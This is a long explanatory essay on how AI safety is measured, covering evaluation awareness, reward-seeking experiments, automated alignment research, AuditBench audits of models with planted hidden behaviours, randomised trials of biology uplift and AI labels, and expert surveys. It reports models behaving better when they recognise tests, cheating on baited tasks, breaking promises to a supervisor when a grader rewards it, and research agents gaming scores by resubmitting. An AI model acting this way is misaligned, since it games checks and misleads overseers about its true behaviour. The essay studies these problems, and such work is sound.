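*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes of the same kind had substantially smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely damaged the model. With the signal suppressed, it misbehaved more often than an unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking models by their ordinary test scores may therefore partly measure how well they recognise tests.

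A simple way to check whether a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested is to tell it so. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task baited with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Over a wider set of baited tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice suspects that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 has mainly become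 better at avoiding recognisable bait.

OpenAI has found that tests can make models look less safe than they are, the opposite of what the evidence above suggests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. The agents were working on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

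Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective or a false one shifted the scores substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned a benchmark and what it measured. If so, scores depend on what the model infers the graders want. They can therefore be too high or too low, and adding a fixed margin would not correct them.

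Apollo Research and OpenAI tested more directly how such guesses affect behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) described in July 2026. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could complete its task only by editing that file. For a late training version of o3, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded finishing broke the promise in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for the other copy. A model that followed the leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. In ordinary training the grader rewards what the developers want, so a before-and-after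 test cannot show whether a model is following their wishes or seeking reward.

One response is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI has begun to replay real conversations, with identifying details removed, to new models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons. The other two are that ordinary tests cover too little and are unrepresentative. Another response is to rely less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour.

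### When AI agents do the research

The largest recent set of before-and-after comparisons comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents invented the training methods. The experiment covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, made-up facts and leaks of private information. For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any of the test questions.

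The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model answers honestly in 60% of cases before training and 70% after, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. For each failure, the agents saw scores from three to five benchmarks, combined as a geometric mean. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, which discourages agents from exploiting the quirks of a single test. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

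Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had done nothing, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would have been about one in 1,000. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Much of the bad behaviour remained, though. In side experiments on flattery, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

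Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. They did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that agents are better researchers. The humans submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 150 will be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, but nobody knows how many would have done so after a second try. The comparison does show that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a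 researcher.

The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5's data, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit.

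### What "well-characterised" leaves out

Chen and colleagues call these failures well characterised because public benchmarks already exist for them. An agent has no benchmark to improve against if nobody has noticed a failure, or if it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to build a test. Rare failures are nearly as difficult because, by the rule of three, even 3,000 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which could mean many failures a day in a widely used product. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and half an hour of training followed by a quick test can't be used to study those. The experiment also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

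Other problems have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people find hard to judge. If agents do this work, they may produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, but with a serious error that neither they nor their human colleagues spot. This could happen even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. The developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align, which is worse than knowing they had failed. Benchmarks protect against this only where they measure the right thing.

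### Tests with a planted flaw

Researchers can test how well investigators find a failure they haven't been told about by planting one in a model. The researchers then know the right answer, which they never do with an ordinary model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The team planted each behaviour in some models with sample conversations that displayed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team used two methods to train them not to.

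The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the model at length and then had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another model to write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format.

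Results varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the tool helped little on models trained on sample conversations and then trained not to confess by the stronger method. As with lists of attacks, the success rate depends on how the researchers created the problem, and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is most like one that arises by accident.

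Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models only from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of them, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. In another example of the difference between efficacy and effectiveness, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool or could not separate the evidence from noise.

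A detection rate makes it possible to say how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw of this kind, and that auditors find such flaws 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has a flaw is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.42}{0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8} \approx 9.5\%$$

The audit has roughly halved the risk, but in practice it would probably achieve less. Every model in AuditBench had a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Real auditors would also have to work out which of their ten guesses, if any, was right. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would do better, though, and much more capable models are now available.

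### Whether the scores measure good behaviour

Anyone relying on any of these tests assumes that a score for deception, for example, measures deception. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. The biology exam that O'Brien and colleagues had to repair had weak construct validity because it rewarded picking the longest answer.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, because people understand targets such as "harmlessness" in different ways. Two benchmarks for the same failure can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

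The review found weaknesses in the choice of questions too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% included material chosen because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Their numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model that gives truthful answers in short invented dialogues may not do so at the end of a long and frustrating task.

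Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a change is an improvement or noise. A fall in deception from 12% to 9% on 200 test questions, for example, could easily be chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These figures describe benchmarks published before 2025, and they are a little uncertain because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well.

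A safety benchmark can also measure general ability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both general ability and the computing used in training. For instance, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions may mostly reward knowledge. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that are empirically separable from general ability.

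Some safety scores pass that test. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, found that resistance to attack had little to do with ability in the competition data it analysed. Comparing a model with its own earlier version also helps, because general ability should differ much less between the two than between different companies' models. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Their check would miss a method that raised the safety score by making the model more capable, but half an hour of training is unlikely to make a model much more capable. The effects of ability and safety training are much harder to separate when a developer compares this year's model with last year's, after months of both.

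## Randomised trials with people

Researchers have to give people a task to find out what they can do with a model's answers, which is the fourth link in the chain from a measure to less harm. Tests on models alone don't show this. Some randomised trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with access to an AI system than with other tools. The size of the uplift limits how much good a safeguard can do. Other trials test a protective measure, such as a label on AI-made text.

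### What random assignment does

Suppose researchers let people choose whether to use a chatbot for a laboratory task, and those who use it do better. Perhaps the chatbot helped, or perhaps abler people chose it. With $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ as before for the outcomes with and without the chatbot, and $E$ for an average, the observed difference between users and non-users is

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{users}] \;+\; \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{users}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-users}]\big)$$

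The left-hand term is the chatbot's effect on the people who used it. The bracketed term is the difference there would have been between the groups if nobody had used a chatbot. Assigning the chatbot at random makes this difference zero on average, because ability, motivation and even traits that nobody thought to measure can't influence who gets it. The groups in any single trial will still differ a little by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large an error this is likely to cause.

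Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial fair, but the result may not hold for other people, other models or later dates. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about these gaps for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Most of their trials recruited whoever was easy to reach, and the median trial was small, with 110 participants. Developers may update a model or change its filters during a trial, so participants do not all get the same treatment. Users also become more skilled, and as AI spreads into everyday software, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that works without it.

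### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory skills that could be misused. Earlier trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten. The Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers.

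The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given safety training but no other teaching, so they had to find out for themselves which methods to follow and which materials to ask for. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

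Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2%). The table adds the results for single tasks, using the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A risk ratio above 1 means the group with the models did better.

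| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

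None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit is in growing cells, where the group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in that task was significant, at 80% against 63%. That comparison is less reliable, though, because attendance was not random, which is the same problem as with the estimate for people who had the colonoscopy.

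Counting only finished tasks misses partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI models than without them in 21 cases. They also used a statistical model of all five tasks together to estimate that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This may be the best single estimate from the trial, but it carries less weight than the registered outcome because the team added the analysis afterwards, when so few people had finished.

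The records suggest why the models didn't help more. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with the models placed their first order for materials sooner, but were no quicker to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants also made little use of the help available, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded a picture for advice. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

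AI helped novices much more in tests taken at a computer than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Scores on written biology questions are therefore a doubtful guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much easier set of tasks. They expected 18.8% of people to finish without the models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample that would detect a gap of that size 90% of the time. But so few people finished that the trial had much less power than planned. The sample-size formula used earlier for rare disasters also works in reverse. With 76 people per group, a starting rate of 6.6% and the usual 80% power, the smallest success rate $r_1$ that the trial could reliably tell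 apart from the starting rate is the solution of

$$76 = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,0.066 \times 0.934 + r_1(1-r_1)\,]}{(r_1 - 0.066)^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_1 \approx 0.22$$

A trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the models more than tripled the success rate, from about 7% to about 22%. The team used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and this lowers the required rate to about 20%. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise to about 12%. By the formula that gives the 22% figure, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, to 13.2%, would take about 317 people per group.

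Power describes what a trial of this size can usually detect, while the confidence interval shows which effects are compatible with the results it got. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with the models to 6.9 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a rise to 22%, which would be a gain of about 15 points. It can't exclude a doubling, which would be a gain of 6.6 points, just inside the interval. The result surprised many experts who had expected more uplift.

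### What the trial implies about safeguards

Nobody in the trial used a model with its safeguards intact, so the trial did not measure what safeguards achieve. It does put a ceiling on what they could have achieved. Let $p_U$ be the success rate with an unfiltered model, $p_S$ the rate with a safeguarded one and $p_I$ the rate with the internet alone. Even a perfect safeguard can only take away the model's help, which leaves people with the internet. Unless a safeguarded model is worse than no model at all,

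$$p_U - p_S \;\leq\; p_U - p_I$$

The right-hand side is the uplift. Its upper limit in this trial was 6.9 percentage points, so a safeguard could hardly have lowered the success rate by more than that.

A real filter would probably achieve less, because a well-designed one would let through much of the help that participants received. Growing cells and assembling DNA are everyday skills in biology, and a filter that blocked questions about them would obstruct thousands of legitimate researchers for each person it was meant to stop.

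The ceiling could also be higher in other circumstances. Active Site studied novices, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps a team of trained scientists, who are better at spotting wrong answers and working out what to ask next. Participants also received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last weeks, and today's models are far more capable. On the other hand, the tasks left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI may help less with those.

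To measure a safeguard's effect directly, a trial would need many more people and a third group, which would use a safeguarded model on tasks that its filter is meant to block. If a newer model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% and a safeguard removed half of this gain, researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each of the two groups with models to detect the safeguard's effect with 80% power.

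The small uplift is a weak reason to delay work on safeguards. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), points out that filters against biological misuse probably took months to develop. If developers start only after a trial finds a dangerous level of uplift, the filters will come too late.

### Labels on AI-made content

Trials of labels are much cheaper because participants only have to read something and answer questions. In one of the most informative, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers at Stanford University showed people messages about four policy proposals. Some people saw a label attributing the message to AI, some saw one attributing it to a human author, and others saw no label. The labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought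 the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so poor execution doesn't explain this result. They were apparently just as willing to accept an argument from a machine. As with Active Site, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British trial in which people judged a text less accurate when it had an AI label. The label had limited effects beyond that. Half of the participants saw the text with the label and half saw it without. The sample was designed to represent the adult population, whereas many earlier studies had relied on volunteers. The two trials may have produced different results on accuracy because they used different texts and samples. Neither gives much reason to expect labels to change what people go on to do.

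Lowering belief in AI-made content is also not always a benefit, since some of it is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe claims illustrated with AI-made images, whether the claims were true or false. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. On a platform where most AI-made images accompany true claims, such labels could do more harm than good.

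*Unspectacular Feed* summarises another experiment, in which labels warning that a post might mislead people were better suited to discouraging them from sharing misinformation than labels that said only that AI had made it. Both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but the AI labels did little to change whether people meant to engage with those posts. The warnings are harder to apply, because somebody has to judge whether each post is misleading instead of just finding out how it was made.

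People may also respond to a labelling rule by avoiding the label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that labelled posts can attract less engagement, which gives their creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. An experiment can't detect this if the researchers attach every label themselves.

### Warnings and protection for vulnerable users

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A randomised trial of such notices, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), is titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Another study described there suggests that doubt may not be enough to stop people accepting errors. Researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and watched 77 people use it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied most heavily on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs, and they accepted misinformation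 even when they had hesitated over it.

Warnings about manipulation look more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies of a short text explaining that people can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot had instructions to argue for. The paper concludes that such a warning helps protect people. It may work better than the standard notice because readers learn what to look out for, though only a trial that compared the two directly could show this. The more specific warning would be hard to use in practice, since someone running a covert campaign will not disclose the chatbot's instructions.

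Trials can show whether companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, cause an average harm that a protective feature could prevent. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika for three weeks or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) appears to report the same trial's results. Among 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

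Companion apps may still need protective features. The worry is about a minority of users, such as people who are severely depressed, and an average over all participants can hide serious harm to a few. If one participant in ten were vulnerable in this way, a trial of 183 people would have about nine of them in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. There were signs that people respond differently. Users who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

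A trial of a protective feature, such as a reminder to take a break, would have to give everyone the same chatbot and switch the feature on for half. To be useful, it would also have to recruit many vulnerable people, and someone would have to be ready to step in if a participant were in danger.

### Why researchers produce so little of this evidence

Measures that seem obviously helpful can backfire once people use them. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that explain their decisions. Researchers built many such systems on the assumption that explanations would help people use AI well, but later experiments showed that explanations can lead people to rely on AI too much and make worse decisions.

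Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline they compared, researchers considered studies with people worthwhile more often than they ran them. They particularly wanted more studies in real settings rather than laboratories. One policy manager said the studies needed for AI policy do not exist yet. Enthusiasm across the field is probably lower than in this sample, because the team recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference and people who dislike such research had less reason to respond.

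Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). One interviewee had designed a complete $300,000 study but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Young researchers who need publications will find it hard to justify a slower and more expensive study with people.

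For Active Site, the main bottleneck was skilled staff, according to METR's article. The trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but the article points out that leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount, including one that cost $2.9 million. Money and staff are both plausible bottlenecks, since a university group may never raise the money, while a well-funded nonprofit still has to find people who can run a laboratory full of beginners.

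Professional culture is another obstacle. Technical researchers in the survey favoured studies with people less strongly than social scientists did, and collaborated less with other disciplines. Some interviewees had advisers who discouraged such work, and one theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss it as "woman" research. Other doubts were about quality. One interviewee called existing trials of how people work with AI poorly designed and badly controlled. Bo and colleagues themselves warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to a study to make it look well founded.

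Researchers also disagree about whether these studies should measure the size of an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study in a laboratory, concluded that pursuing statistical power makes little sense, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Active Site's records support part of this argument, because they explain the participants' difficulties much better than the success rates do. But a government deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs some idea of how much harm it prevents, which a detailed description of ten people can't provide.

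Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with practitioners. The results of three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

The time that trials take may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR's article therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. This works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards when a trial after release gives a worrying result, which they can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

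## Surveys of experts on which measures work

Researchers can test a measure in a laboratory or a trial only if they can apply it in some cases and not in others. They cannot do that with a national law or a measure that is still only a proposal, so they ask experts to predict what would happen.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest design is an agreement scale, on which experts rate a statement about a measure from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each rating takes seconds, so a survey can cover dozens of measures, but the ratings don't show how large an effect the experts expect. An expert who thinks audits would cut a risk by 5% and one who thinks they would cut it by 80% can both strongly agree that audits reduce it.

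Researchers can also make experts choose between measures, for example by asking for the ten best on a list, so that they can't approve of everything. The resulting ranking shows which measures experts prefer, but not whether the one in tenth place does any good.

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the organisers show participants how the others answered and why, and participants may revise their answers. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and repeating the survey should clear up disagreements caused only by misunderstood questions.

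A conditional forecast demands the most. The expert gives the probability of a precisely defined harm $H$ by a certain date, once on the assumption that a measure $M$ is in place and once on the assumption that it is not. The expert's estimate of the effect is then

$$P(H \mid \text{no } M) - P(H \mid M)$$

This is an absolute risk reduction, but it is based on beliefs instead of observations. To estimate it, the expert needs a view on every step between the measure and the harm.

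The difference between an expert's forecasts with and without a measure equals the measure's effect only if the expert imagines that everything else stays the same. Governments often tighten rules after a near-disaster, so an expert told only that a strict law has passed may infer that the world has become more dangerous, and raise the forecast. This confounding would make the law look less useful than the expert believes it is.

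### Asking what developers should do

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), an early and much-cited survey, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Fifty-one replied between late April and early May 2023, and about half of them worked for developers.

On average, 85.2% of the experts agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits and red-teaming. The least popular idea, that developers should notify one another before releasing a powerful model, still averaged 0.4 on a scale from -2 to 2.

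The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to decide whether outside audits sound sensible, but not to consider who would carry them out and what they would catch. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording had raised agreement, but they considered this an advantage because others could work out the details of practices that already had broad support.

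The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two reviewers assess the survey. Both rated it highly, but *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes several criticisms. One reviewer suspected that the sample contained too many people who already favoured strict safety norms, and asked whether respondents would still support red-teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The other pointed out that some statements described what developers already did or planned to do, so their employees could be expected to approve.

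The answers are consistent with this second reviewer's suspicion. On average, developers' staff agreed with the statements more (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from nonprofits and think tanks (1.36). Developers' staff were less supportive than academics of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5 compared with 1.5), but the groups were so small that the difference on a single statement could be due to chance.

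### Asking whether measures reduce risk

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, who rated whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and serious threats to public health, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

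Eight measures did well on both questions. The table shows the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Audits of the model by outsiders before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
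| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Incident reporting, risk assessments and outside audits ranked highest overall. Almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits in their ten choices. In written comments, many compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation, and several wanted reports to cover near misses as well as harm. Others worried that assessments by a company's own staff would be biased towards release.

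These percentages describe the measures' efficacy under ideal conditions, not their effectiveness in practice. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. Several experts objected that a great deal depended on these assumptions, and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures.

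The assumptions may also have changed the order, because an instruction to imagine a competent institution most helps the measures that rely on one, including the top three in the table. An incident report prevents nothing until somebody reads it and acts, and an audit achieves little if the auditor has poor access to the model or nobody has to respond to the findings. A filter blocks at least some requests even if the regulator does nothing.

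In 2023, 98% of respondents said that developers should have outsiders audit their models. In 2024, 62% to 87% said that such audits would reduce a given risk, depending on the risk. The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figures do not show that experts lost faith in audits. An expert may want companies to publish how they make decisions because the public has a right to know, without expecting this to reduce harm. Another may believe that halting all large training runs would reduce risk but oppose it as too costly. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their figures as endorsements, since they did not ask the experts to weigh costs.

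### The Delphi study of 2026

Neither survey estimated how much any risk would fall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts rated 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them.

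The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each risk in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For the risk that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, the mean estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations (a relative reduction of 44%). For competition between developers or states, the mean estimate fell from 16.6% to 7% (a reduction of 58%). Even with pragmatic mitigations, the mean estimate was at least 5% for every risk.

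The experts may have had different policies in mind when they estimated that pragmatic mitigations would remove about half the danger, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. One may have imagined companies running a few more tests, and another a licensing system with inspectors. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers. The experts did not rate any single measure, so the result can't help anyone choose between audits and filters.

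The estimates were also nearly certain to fall, because the same people answered both questions. Someone who has just put a risk at 20% is unlikely to raise it when told that governments are making cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The size of the change is more informative, but Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks have more room to fall. They could not separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce, and they suggest another Delphi study of the measures themselves.

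### Forecasts with specific safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful numbers, because its forecasts concern a defined harm and named measures. The researchers, led by the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts who need not know the subject. They asked both groups how likely it was that in 2028 humans would cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, whether by accident or on purpose.

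In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that two kinds of measure were in place. Under the first, AI developers would have to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious.

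AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in this scenario, and the measures take away 0.85:

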